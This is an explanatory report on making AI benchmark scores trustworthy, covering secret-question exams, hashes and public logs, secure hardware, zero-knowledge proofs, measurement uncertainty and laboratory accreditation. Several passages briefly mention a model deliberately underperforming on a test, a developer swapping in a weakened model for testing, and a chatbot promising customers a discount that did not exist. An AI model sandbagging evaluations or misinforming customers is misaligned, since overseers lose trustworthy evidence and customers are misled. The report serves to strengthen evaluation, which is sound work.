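The site's data was licensed for anyone to copy and adapt, so others can rebuild the site. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face has been working on a revival in which AI agents extract results from papers to generate leaderboards. Rogge was checking the results himself, so for now the new site also depends on one person.

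A private test has no public copy to rescue. Its operator therefore needs a succession plan while it is still in business. The two cases suggest what the plan should contain:

- a named successor that doesn't develop models ranked on the test
- an encrypted copy of the questions, graders and run records, held by an independent organisation
- the events that trigger a handover, including a sale of the operator as well as its closure
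- written confirmation that the successor may use the questions
- a published fingerprint of the files, so that the successor can show it received the same ones

Organisations can easily forget to confirm who holds the rights to a test set. OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems it commissioned, so an organisation that took over from Epoch AI would probably need OpenAI's agreement to keep using them. A sale needs as much care as a closure, because the buyer could be a developer whose models are ranked, or could depend on one for revenue.

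### Examinations with secret questions

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing AI models in a similar way to school and professional examinations, whose organisers also have to keep questions secret and results credible. Questions would stay secret until the test, every model would run in the same sealed environment, and software would log and sign all inputs and outputs. Used questions would be retired and made public.

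The researchers built a prototype, PeerBench, which works in five steps:

1. A contributor writes a test and a scoring program, and fixes both with a cryptographic commitment.
2. The system sends the questions to all registered models. The contributor stores the answers and calculates the scores.
3. At least three reviewers see random portions of the test as images and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
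4. The system weights the test by its average rating and the contributor's reputation. Poor tests count for little or nothing.
5. The test retires, and the platform publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews.

In the full design, contributors and reviewers also deposit money that they lose for misconduct.

The prototype has one important weakness compared with a sealed examination. Models answer from servers that their developers provide, so each developer receives the questions the first time it takes part. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that this could help the developer's next model until those questions are retired. They argue that the fairest method would be to write the questions before a model's release, test all models at the same time and never reuse a question. That would require a constant supply of good new questions, and scores from different rounds would be hard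 to compare.

Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings correlate with the consensus, so a reviewer who is the only one to notice a serious fault is likely to lose reputation.

Secret tests also reduce public scrutiny. Outside auditors found many of the faults in Sierra's tests because anyone could read the tasks. In PeerBench, only a few reviewers see parts of a live test, so a fault can affect every score until the test is retired. To address this, PeerBench proposes keeping old questions available for practice, publishing statistics on each test's topics and difficulty, appointing a board from several institutions with rotating membership, and eventually releasing every question. These measures would help, but someone may act on a score before the public can check the questions. FrontierMath's errors, for example, remained in use for about a year and a half.

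Eventually publishing the test would not suit the hypothetical developer, because its 200 tasks would still be dangerous after the test was retired. Outside reviewers would have to read the tasks in confidence before the test and recheck the grading afterwards.

### Commitments, signatures and public logs

Cryptographic methods make it possible to detect changes without trusting the person who keeps the record. Each one proves something narrow.

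| Method | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A file is the same one that someone fixed earlier | Who had already read it, and whether the questions are good |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved this exact record | Whether the record is true, and whether someone stole the key |
| Append-only public log | Nobody has changed or removed an entry since outsiders saved the log's fingerprint | Runs that nobody entered |
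| Attested secure hardware | Particular code tested a particular model on particular questions and produced this result | Flaws in the hardware or the test, and a model that deliberately underperforms |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with fixed but secret weights produced these answers | How the developer trained the model, and whether the test is good |

None of these methods detects a faulty grader. If HAL had signed and logged its airline scores, every check would have passed even though half of the Generalist scaffold's runs were missing from the grading.

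A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and if the function is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. On 1 June, the day before testing begins, the hypothetical developer could make a hash commitment by publishing the hash of a file containing its 200 tasks, its grader and its threshold of 100. An auditor who later received the file could recompute the hash and confirm that the developer had not substituted harder tasks to keep the score low.

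A short secret can be guessed from its fingerprint. If the developer committed only to its result, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all the numbers from 0 to 200 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the result before hashing it, then reveals the string along with the result.

**Signatures.** To sign a result, the developer creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It uses the secret key to sign the full record, including the score, the versions and the fraction of runs graded. Anyone with the public key can check that the record hasn't changed since it was signed. The developer could still sign a second record with a different score and show only that one, so signed records belong in a public log.

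**Public logs.** In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed, because each new fingerprint depends on the one before. For example, a toy rule could multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the new score and keep the last three digits, starting from 17. In this invented example, the developer reruns the 12 ungraded tasks and the total rises from 92 to 101, which is over the threshold. If someone later changes the 101 to 99, the score no longer matches its recorded fingerprint.

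| Entry | Score | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June, first run | 92 | 619 | 619 |
| 9 June, ungraded tasks rerun | 101, later changed to 99 | 290 | 288 |
| 1 July, next version of the model | 88 | 078 | 016 |

The first fingerprint is 31 × 17 + 92 = 619. The change to the second entry also changes the third fingerprint, so anyone who saved the number 078 in July would notice. This toy rule is easy to cheat, since changing the last score to 150 would restore 078. Real hash functions make finding such a change impractical.

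If no outsider has saved a fingerprint of the log, the operator can rewrite the whole log undetected. The operator could also show different logs to different people, so they need to compare their copies. Preregistration is still necessary because a log doesn't reveal runs that nobody entered. Still, the three methods require few resources and work with ordinary software, so publishers of important scores have little reason not to use them.

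### Evaluation inside secure hardware

A log protects a result only after someone has entered it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extend the protection to the test itself. They use a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. The procedure has five steps:

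1. The secure environment starts a published program and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that identifies both.
2. The developer checks this statement, encrypts its model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with its questions and test code.
3. The program runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a record that links the fingerprints of the model, code and questions to the result, and the program sends the record to a public log.
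5. Users can later receive signed proof that an answer came from the same model.

This would solve much of the custody problem, because the developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the model's weights.

The researchers tested the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language and did not involve agents.

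| | Secure environment | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The secure environment cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. If each of the hypothetical developer's 200 tasks used 100,000 tokens, the secure test would cost about $1,160 and take 126 days on one machine. The same test on the GPU would cost $24 and take a little over a day. The developer could afford the secure test but would need many machines to finish it in a reasonable time.

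Accuracy is the more serious problem for a safety decision. The secure environment had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it, and the attested score applies only to the compressed version. Compression explains only part of the difference in accuracy, since the secure run also had less room for context. Even so, a compressed model might score below a danger threshold that the full model would exceed.

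Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in security features to reduce the extra cost to about five times. When they wrote, that technology could not split a model across several GPUs, as the largest models require.

The parties must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such environments. The parties could run the same test on hardware from several manufacturers and compare the results. That would make a false result less likely but a leak more likely, since breaking any one system would expose the model or the questions.

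### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and they rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies one type, which produces short proofs that are quick to check, to AI test results.

The developer converts its model into a long list of arithmetic constraints and publishes a hash of the model's weights. It then runs the test as usual and, for every output, generates a proof that a model with those weights produced it from the given input. It publishes the proofs as a bundle, or combines them into one proof of the overall score if it wants to keep the individual answers private. The bundle is more useful to outsiders because they can look for problems that don't show in the overall score,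 such as lower accuracy for some groups of people.

| Model | Parameters | Time to create one proof | Time to check it | Size of the file needed to create it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

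A language model needs one proof for each token it generates, so nanoGPT took about 46 minutes per token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32,000 times as many parameters, but this gives only a rough comparison because proving time depends on the number of operations, and developers can create many proofs in parallel. South and colleagues concluded that the method was too slow for the most advanced models. Their measurements date from 2024 and come from a tool designed to work with any kind of model, so specialised systems may be faster. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described the approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

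Tests of agents would be even harder. A proof for a coding task would have to cover every token in the right order and then the execution of the finished code.

The method could still be useful for spot checks. A provider can answer users immediately and create a proof only when someone challenges an answer. If the provider secretly uses a different model for 5% of requests and can't prove those answers, someone who challenges 50 random answers has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>) of catching it. This matters for the 92-of-200 case, because a developer could submit a weakened model for testing and release a stronger one. Challenges after release could expose that switch, which a proof of the test score would not.

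### A leaderboard without a central operator

With all of these methods, someone still has to choose the questions and run the leaderboard. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose to divide this work among many participants and record the results on a blockchain, a public log that no single organisation controls. Their leaderboard has four phases:

1. A sponsor submits an encrypted set of questions, publishes its hash and deposits money that it can lose if the set is poor.
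2. Developers register a fixed version of each model and also pay a deposit. If they withdraw a model, its score becomes invalid.
3. Several independent computers process each question and compare outputs.
4. Graders score the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the system records the combined score permanently.

The rules address problems like those on Arena. A developer could no longer test one model and release another, or delete a bad score, without leaving evidence. It could still try many variants in private and register only the best.

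Huang and colleagues tested other parts of TRUST, such as its checks on agents' actions, but not the leaderboard, which is only a design. The leaderboard would also give more people access to the test questions, since every computer that processes them could store a copy. Developers of closed models would have to give their weights to strangers or have the models answer from the developers' own servers. For a test of dangerous capabilities, either choice could be worse than relying on one careful custodian.

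The wider system's guarantees hold only if fewer than a third of participants are dishonest. The analysis also assumes that graders make mistakes independently, but AI graders often share weaknesses, so several can agree on a wrong score. The design lets developers dispute a result, but nobody can delete the original entry. A correction would therefore have to appear beside it, and people who copy scores from the leaderboard would need to check for one.

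## Applying measurement traceability to AI scores

Readers can't tell from a permanent record of reported scores whether 46% from one harness means the same as 46% from another, or how far either figure could be off by chance. Shops that sell goods by weight have a similar problem because each has its own scale. Metrology, the science of measurement, addresses this problem through metrological traceability, often called measurement traceability.

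### From a shop scale to the kilogram

The standard definition of *metrological traceability* is in the International Vocabulary of Metrology, which eight international organisations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). A result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference and each calibration contributes to the result's uncertainty. Calibrating an instrument means comparing it with a standard of known value and uncertainty, then using the comparison to convert the instrument's readings into results.

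The chain for a shop scale might begin with an inspector's test weight. A calibration company has compared that weight with its working standard, and the working standard with a better reference standard that it rarely uses. The company occasionally sends the reference standard to a national institute, which relates it to the kilogram. NIST, the US institute, describes the company's part of the chain this way. The uncertainties in the table are invented and apply to a mass of 1 kg.

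| Link | Uncertainty it adds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| National institute's standard | 0.03 mg | 0.03 mg |
| Company's reference standard | 0.04 mg | 0.05 mg |
| Company's working standard | 0.12 mg | 0.13 mg |
| Inspector's test weight | 0.84 mg | 0.85 mg |
| Shop scale | 300 mg | 300 mg |

Independent uncertainties combine in quadrature, as the square root of the sum of their squares. The second total is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 mg. The total can't shrink along the chain, and the largest component dominates it. Here the scale's own uncertainty of 300 mg makes those from all the earlier links negligible. That is accurate enough for selling apples but not for dispensing medicine.

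Until 2019 the traceability chain for mass ended at a metal cylinder, the international prototype of the kilogram. Metrologists used it only once every 50 years, according to Possolo, Bruce and Watters in NIST's guide, *Metrological Traceability*. Measuring a very small mass took a long series of comparisons, each adding uncertainty. The kilogram is now defined by a constant of nature, so a laboratory with the right equipment can start the chain from the definition.

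### Only results are traceable

Possolo and colleagues stress that only a measurement result can be traceable, not an instrument, a laboratory or an organisation. Using a weight that NIST calibrated doesn't by itself make a result traceable, because whoever provides the result has to document the whole chain of calibrations and state the uncertainty. The user then judges whether the claim holds. NIST's *GMP 13*, a template for this documentation, also rejects the common practice of citing a NIST test number as proof of traceability. It would therefore be wrong to call a leaderboard traceable, whoever ran it.

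"Traceability" can also mean the documented history of an object, so JCGM recommends the full term, "metrological traceability", where the two meanings could be confused. A provenance record gives an AI score traceability in the sense of documented history. For example, it identifies the grader but contains no calibration of the grader.

The traceability of AI scores can also be confused with the traceability of measurement data that passes through AI systems, which Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) works on. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson et al., 2024) describes an NPL project in which machine learning helps to recalibrate a thermometer that drifts at high temperatures. In that project the AI is part of the measuring instrument, but in an evaluation it is the thing being measured, so a traceable thermometer reading doesn't show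 how to make a benchmark score traceable.

### What the links could be for an AI score

A score of 92 out of 200 is a count. As an example of a count in metrology, Possolo and colleagues describe a technician who finds that 63 of 100 white blood cells are neutrophils. Saying that the result is traceable to the number 1 would be true but useless. The technician also needs a standard for what counts as a neutrophil, such as a varied collection of reference images. Similarly, an evaluator needs a standard for what counts as a solved task.

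Three kinds of reference could take the place of the weights.

| Reference | What the evaluator does with it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Task set with agreed answers | Gives every model the same fixed tasks | Whether two scores refer to the same thing |
| Model with fixed weights and an agreed score | Runs it before testing a new model | The harness |
| Runs that experts have graded | Compares the automatic grader's verdicts with theirs | The grader |

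NIST's testing programme AITE is a candidate source of reference tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes common data, metrics and scoring, with hidden datasets that outside experts can contribute. To serve as a reference, such a dataset would also need a stated uncertainty for its answers and a guarantee that nobody changes it without issuing a new version.

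Experts can agree on the answers to questions more easily than on how difficult the questions are. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises its publication AI 800-3 (February 2026), estimated how hard the questions in GPQA Diamond were for 22 models. These estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. An institute that wanted to certify difficulty would have to measure it with models, and the values might depend on which models it used.

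*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluators already use baseline models as reference points. A reference model would be a baseline with saved weights and an agreed score. Suppose many careful runs have put that score at 120 of 200 tasks, with an uncertainty of 2 tasks, and a single run typically varies by 3. If the model then scores 111 on a new harness, the difference of 9 tasks is 2.5 times the combined uncertainty, √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6, so the evaluator should look for a fault before testing anything else.

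A reference model can reveal a fault in a harness but can't fully calibrate it, because the same fault can affect models very differently. On HAL's airline test, grading the missing runs raised the Generalist score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 8 points and that of DeepSeek V3 by 20. It would therefore be a mistake to add 9 tasks to every other model's score. A reference weight can calibrate a scale because the scale responds in nearly the same way to all objects of the same mass, but a harness's effect on scores varies more from model to model. Several different reference models would reveal more faults than one model would.

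**Expert grading** is the closest of the three to an ordinary calibration. Suppose experts re-grade 100 runs, chosen at random from tests like the developer's, and disagree with the automatic grader on four of them, twice in each direction. The errors cancel, so the score needs no correction, but the estimate of zero net error has an uncertainty of about √(0.04/100) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If all four had been correct solutions that the grader marked wrong, the evaluator would raise the score by 4 points, with about the same uncertainty. Experts also make mistakes, so a full calculation would include their disagreements with one another.

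### Two proposals for a metrology of AI

Treating benchmarks as measuring instruments goes back at least to Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo's *Metrology for AI* (2019). They objected that AI researchers compared systems without asking whether the benchmark could detect small differences between them. Their example was WS353, a list of 353 word pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 10. Researchers scored each AI system by how well it matched these ratings, so they compared the ratings to the original metre rod.

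The similarity ratings in WS353 turned out to be imprecise. Ratings of the same pair had an average standard deviation of 1.7 points. Welty and colleagues also collected new ratings under the original guidelines, and some scores changed substantially. The similarity of "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, presumably because the world had changed since the first raters answered. In a third experiment, people judged which of two pairs was more similar. Their judgments agreed with the ratings 95% of the time only when the pairs were at least 1.8 points apart, and about 46% of all differences in WS353 are smaller than that.

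Welty and colleagues then re-examined four published systems and concluded that WS353 could not distinguish between them. This conclusion may be too strong. Their statistical test treated the ratings behind each system's score as separate samples, although the same 13 people supplied them all, and a paired test would have been more sensitive. When they scored the systems against two new sets of ratings, the scores dropped sharply but the order stayed the same. So the benchmark may have supported a ranking even though the scores depended on who did the rating and when.

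In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used "metrology" in a broader sense, calling for a separate profession of "model metrology". They argued that the people who build AI models shouldn't also build most of the tests, just as biologists no longer grind their own lenses. The profession's tests would cover a specific job with clear limits, generate new examples each time, and be easy for a customer to adapt. They mention an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline didn't offer. High scores on general benchmarks had not predicted that failure, but an airline could test for it by having another model play difficult customers and checking each answer against the company's rules.

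Traceability depends on a reference that stays the same, whereas Saxon and colleagues want tests that keep changing so that models can't memorise them. An operator could combine the two proposals by including the same small, secret set of tasks in every version and using the results on those tasks to link the versions. The link would last only as long as the tasks stayed secret.

### What measurement institutes are doing

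National institutes have begun to work on AI evaluation, so far mainly on methods. The UK government is paying NPL to run a Centre for AI Measurement. The official contract notice, Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before tax for the four years to March 2030. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists the Centre's aims, which include defining what an AI test measures and quantifying its uncertainty. The launch programme for 10 November 2026 included a talk on measurement protocols for AI. The Centre is still choosing its first problems, and Crick's *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (2026) reported that it asked for evidence on this until 9 October.

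NIST has gone furthest on statistics, with AI 800-3, but much is left to do. Its November 2025 report on a pilot evaluation called ARIA listed "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the things NIST was still developing.

The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote in April 2026, has a new chapter on properties that are categories instead of amounts, such as blood group, with an entry for "examination traceability". A grader's verdict of "solved" or "not solved" is also a category, so the new terms could describe the comparison between an automatic grader and human experts. The chapter draws mainly on a vocabulary for clinical laboratories, so evaluators would be using it for a new purpose.

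A November 2025 workshop on AI and measurement uncertainty concluded that metrologists and AI researchers first need a shared terminology (JCGM, *28th Meeting*, 2026). Metrologists don't fully agree among themselves either, and the draft keeps the old definition of "measurement uncertainty" because JCGM's two working groups couldn't agree on a new one.

A traceability chain for AI scores would need a certified task set or reference model with a stated uncertainty at the top, and no institute seems to offer one.

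### The uncertainty of 92 out of 200

Evaluators can still calculate an uncertainty without such a reference. Suppose that all 200 of the hypothetical developer's runs reached the grader and the model solved 92. If *p* is the share solved and *n* the number of tasks, the standard uncertainty from the choice of tasks is

u = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.46 × 0.54/200) ≈ 0.035

The other two components are assumptions. I.e., nobody has measured them for this test.

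| Component | Standard uncertainty | Share of the total variance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 0.035 | 49% | Calculated from the score |
| Grader | 0.02 | 16% | Assumed; matches the re-grading example above |
| Harness | 0.03 | 35% | Assumed |

Combining the three uncertainties in quadrature gives √(0.035² + 0.02² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.05. Metrologists usually multiply this by a coverage factor of 2 to get a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The result is 46% ± 10 points, or roughly 72 to 112 tasks. The threshold of 100 tasks lies inside that range, and a developer's decision rule determines how it should act in that case.

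The harness figure of 0.03 is plausible but rough. It corresponds to a range of about 10 points if all values within the range are equally likely, because the standard uncertainty is then half the range divided by √3. Changing the computing resources moved scores by 6 points in Anthropic's experiment, and changing the scaffold moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points.

The calculation makes several further assumptions:

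- The tasks are an independent random sample of all the tasks that matter.
- The three sources of error are unrelated and roughly follow a normal distribution.
- The evaluator has corrected every known bias, such as a grader that is too strict.
- The model did its best. No formula here covers a model that deliberately underperforms.

The first is the most doubtful. If the 200 tasks came in groups of ten similar tasks, and results within a group had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the variance from the choice of tasks would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The final range would grow from ±10 to about ±14 points.

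The uncertainty also depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide a range for benchmark accuracy. If the model always solves 80 of the 200 tasks, never solves 96 and solves the other 24 half the time, its average is 92, and repeated runs on the same tasks would have a standard deviation of only √(24 × 0.25) ≈ 2.4 tasks, or 1.2 points. With the grader and harness components included, the range is about ±8 points. This narrower range fits the wording of the developer's rule, which refers to these 200 tasks, but the wider range is more relevant to the rule's purpose because the danger extends beyond them.

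A developer must run each task several times, though perhaps not many, to find out which tasks an AI model solves only some of the time. On the data in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a statistical model using five trials per task gave results close to a reference based on 80.

Increasing the number of tasks from 200 to 800 would narrow the range in the original calculation only from ±10 to ±8 points. Even an unlimited number would leave ±7, because the grader and harness components don't depend on the number of tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that more tasks won't always fix an agent leaderboard. Beyond a certain point, the developer would do better to spend money on measuring the two assumed components.

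Several methods can estimate how much different factors affect an AI score. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* applies its model to different prompt templates to estimate how much the choice of prompt matters. *AI Cartography* (2026) splits the variation among leaderboard scores into parts due to the model's architecture, the benchmark, the contributor, later decisions about tuning and deployment, and combinations of these. Each part's share is its variance divided by the total variance. A leaderboard's past results can't isolate causes as cleanly as an experiment because contributors don't choose their models and settings at random. The most direct approach is to run the same model in several harnesses and see how much the score changes.

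### Objections to calling a score traceable

A reference doesn't have to be a unit such as the kilogram, so capability's lack of a unit is the weakest objection to applying traceability to AI scores, though the most obvious. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022) says the reference can also be the certified value of a reference material. Possolo and colleagues add that even a ranking can be traceable. For example, geologists measure a mineral's hardness on the Mohs scale by testing which of ten reference minerals it scratches.

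But a result can be traceable only to the reference actually used, so 46% on one task set and 46% on another are not equal amounts of anything. The share of tasks solved is a proper quantity, and the calculation above is valid for it, but a rise from 46% to 50% need not be the same increase in capability as a rise from 90% to 94%. The Mohs scale is similar in that it ranks minerals by hardness, but the distances between ranks are not meaningful. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) seeks scales that extend beyond single benchmarks. METR estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in hours. Hours are a unit, but these hours measure how long people took to do the tasks and would change with different people.

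**The tasks are not a random sample.** Task authors write tasks that they can think of and that a grader can check. This objection is largely correct. An evaluator can avoid it by making a claim only about the fixed task set, or partly answer it by accounting for groups of similar tasks. Neither approach covers the kinds of tasks that nobody wrote, and those tasks may matter most when evaluating a dangerous capability.

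Models can also change while their names stay the same. Metrology deals with this kind of change by dating its results. A NIST calibration applies only to a particular device at the time of the test, and a user who needs to know about drift sends the device back. An evaluator can do the same with a model whose weights are saved and identified by a hash. This works less well with a hosted model, because the provider could change it the day after the test. For the same reason, a reference model needs to be open-weight or held by a custodian.

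**Agreement with a reference doesn't show that the test measures danger.** There is no good reply to this objection, and metrologists don't attempt one. JCGM warns in its notes to the definition that traceability doesn't ensure an adequate uncertainty or an absence of mistakes. A doctor with a perfectly traceable neutrophil count still has to decide whether the patient is ill. Saxon and colleagues make a similar point about exams, on which a good student and a sheet of paper with the answers on it would both score 100%. Evidence that the 200 tasks measure real danger has to come from other sources, such as studies of what people can do with the model's help.

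### Documented comparability

For most AI scores today, "documented comparability" is a more accurate claim than traceability. It means that the evaluator has published evidence showing which other scores a result can fairly be compared with. Evaluators should avoid the phrase "metrologically comparable", because the International Vocabulary of Metrology defines it to mean that results are traceable to the same reference.

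The hypothetical developer could write:

> The model solved 92 of the 200 tasks in version 1-C (46% ± 10 points, coverage factor 2). The uncertainty includes an assumed 3 points for differences between harnesses. In the same harness, the reference model solved 118 tasks, compared with its agreed score of 120. Experts re-graded 100 comparable runs and disagreed with the grader on four.

An outsider with access to the records could check every sentence in the statement, and the one figure that rests on judgement is labeled as such. The statement doesn't claim that 46% on this test equals 46% on another.

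It would become accurate to call an AI score "traceable" if an institute certified the task set and its answers, kept them fixed and stated their uncertainty, and if evaluators calibrated their graders against expert judgements and documented the uncertainty. Even then, the score would be traceable only to that task set. Laboratories would still have to show that they get the same result from the same model, which is one of the things accreditation bodies check.

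## How laboratory accreditation works and how it would apply to evaluation operators

Few readers of an AI score can repeat the test, so they need another reason to trust whoever ran it. People who send drinking water to a laboratory have the same problem. In water testing, an accreditation body checks whether the laboratory can perform a particular test properly, and checks again later.

### From the laboratory to a result accepted abroad

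Laboratory accreditation starts with ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The current edition (ISO, 2017) applies to any organisation that does laboratory work, regardless of how many people it employs.

A laboratory that follows the standard can ask an accreditation body to assess it. IAS, a US accreditation body, describes the steps in its guide *Testing Laboratories*. The laboratory lists the tests it wants covered and sends in its documents. IAS reviews the documents and chooses assessors who know the technical field. The assessors examine the laboratory's management, staff, methods and equipment, and the laboratory must correct any faults they find before IAS grants accreditation.

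Accreditation covers only the tests named in its scope. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2025) for Tachyon Dynamics, a small company in Virginia, lists three kinds of test on information systems and the numbered NIST method for each. If the company started testing language models, its certificate would not be evidence that it tested them competently.

The accreditation body must meet its own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and other accreditation bodies evaluate it. Those that pass can join an international arrangement whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. In Korea, according to KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories*, customers receive accredited reports only for tests within a laboratory's scope of accreditation.

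Until the end of 2025 there were two international arrangements, one run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and one by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt mainly with certification bodies. A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, replaced both on 1 January 2026 (IAF, 2026), and existing accreditations remain valid. ANAB, another US accreditation body, expects the old ILAC and IAF marks to stay in use until at least 1 January 2029 (*Global Accreditation Cooperation*), so for several years a valid test report may carry either an old mark or the new one. Regulators can still refuse a foreign report, and IAF has asked them to refer to the new arrangement in their laws.

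Certification, which people often confuse with accreditation, is a third party's statement that a product, person or management system meets a standard. A company certified to ISO 9001, for example, has shown an auditor that it manages quality in an orderly way, but the auditor hasn't checked whether the company can perform a specific test.

### How a laboratory keeps or loses its accreditation

ISO/IEC 17011 limits each accreditation cycle to five years and requires an assessment at least every two years. Accreditation bodies can choose shorter periods. For example, IAS (2026) accredited a certification body in Taiwan for a four-year cycle, on condition that it passes periodic assessments and corrects any faults.

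An accreditation body can suspend or withdraw all or part of a laboratory's scope, and a laboratory can also request a suspension. KOLAS's *Suspension and withdrawal* is a public list of such cases in Korea, with the affected scopes and dates. Its 19 entries include a food safety centre that voluntarily suspended all its scopes for six months from May 2026. Readers can use such a list to check whether a laboratory was accredited on the day of a test, which matters more than whether it is accredited now.

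A customer who disputes a result complains to the laboratory first. Under ISO/IEC 17025, someone who took no part in the disputed work must decide or approve the outcome, and the laboratory should acknowledge the complaint and report on progress where possible. If this doesn't settle the dispute, the customer can complain to the accreditation body. Liu had no accreditation body to turn to when the maintainers of the τ-bench code did not reply to a report of errors.

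### What ISO/IEC 17025 would require of an operator

The standard was not written for AI, but most of its requirements translate easily.

| Subject and clause | What a laboratory must do | Duty for an evaluation operator |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality (4.1) | Keep looking for commercial and other pressures on its results, and reduce them | Record payments from ranked developers; keep sales staff away from ranking rules and grading |
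| Staff (6.2) | Show that staff can judge whether a deviation matters | Employ someone who understands the harness and grader in detail |
| Method validation (7.2) | Show that a method it developed or changed is fit for its purpose | Try the grader on runs with known outcomes, and again after each change |
| Technical records (7.5) | Keep enough detail to repeat the test; keep original data after any amendment | Save run logs, settings and versions; date and sign each change |
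| Uncertainty (7.6) | Calculate it, or estimate it where the method rules out a rigorous calculation | Publish a range and label the assumed parts |
| Checks on results (7.7) | Record checks so that trends are visible | Run a reference model regularly and plot its score and graded fraction |
| Amended reports (7.8) | Identify the change and refer to the original report | Give a corrected score a new version and link it to the old one |
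| Faulty work (7.10) | Consider the effect on earlier results and tell customers where necessary | Find every score that the same fault touched and notify known users |
| Data systems (7.11) | Validate software before use and protect data from tampering | Apply this to the harness, the results database and the public table |

Accredited laboratories use automated equipment, and A2LA warned in July 2026 that its software can run without errors and still calculate the wrong quantity. For example, the American and international methods for measuring a plastic's stiffness by stretching a sample define the result differently. A laboratory that reports the international test but uses software with the American definition hasn't performed the test it claims. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by reporting a τ-bench score from a grader that checks tool calls, because the benchmark's own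 rule is to check the final database.

The other problem is automatic self-checks that leave no data behind. Some radio-testing systems measure the signal lost in their own cables and correct for it, but keep no record that would show a trend. A2LA considers this a problem under clause 7.7, even if everything appears to work. Similarly, a record of how many runs reached the grader would have revealed HAL's ungraded runs.

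Following ISO/IEC 17025 would probably have exposed all four errors Liu found. For example, comparing costs with a provider's bill would have revealed the double counting. But the standard doesn't specify which checks a laboratory needs for a particular test, so the operator's staff or the assessor would still have had to think of that comparison.

The duty to notify customers is harder to apply to leaderboards, because a laboratory knows who ordered each report, while a leaderboard's readers are mostly anonymous. An operator could let readers register for corrections, as buyers of some appliances register for safety recalls.

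ISO/IEC 17025 also doesn't require a laboratory to be independent of the company whose products it tests. Manufacturers can have their own accredited laboratories if they manage pressures on staff that could bias the results. The developer in the 92-of-200 case could therefore seek accreditation for its own evaluation team, and "accredited" on the report would not mean that an outsider had run the test.

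### Which standard fits which role

An operator that runs models itself, as HAL's team and Epoch AI do, closely resembles a testing laboratory. A site that only collects finished scores does no testing, so it has no laboratory work to accredit.

Benchmark authors are more like producers of reference materials, such as milk powder with a certified calcium content that laboratories use to check their instruments. ISO 17034 requires the producer to show that the bottles in a batch are alike, that the contents stay stable, and how it arrived at the certified value. A benchmark author can easily meet the first requirement by publishing a hash of the files. The certified value corresponds to the reference answer, where benchmark authors often fall short, as they did with FrontierMath.

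Stability is the hardest requirement to transfer to AI evaluations. A file of test questions doesn't decay, but once models have trained on it, a high score is weaker evidence of ability. The test's producer can't predict when that will happen, so it can't set a reliable expiry date. It can only watch for signs of memorisation and withdraw the test when they appear.

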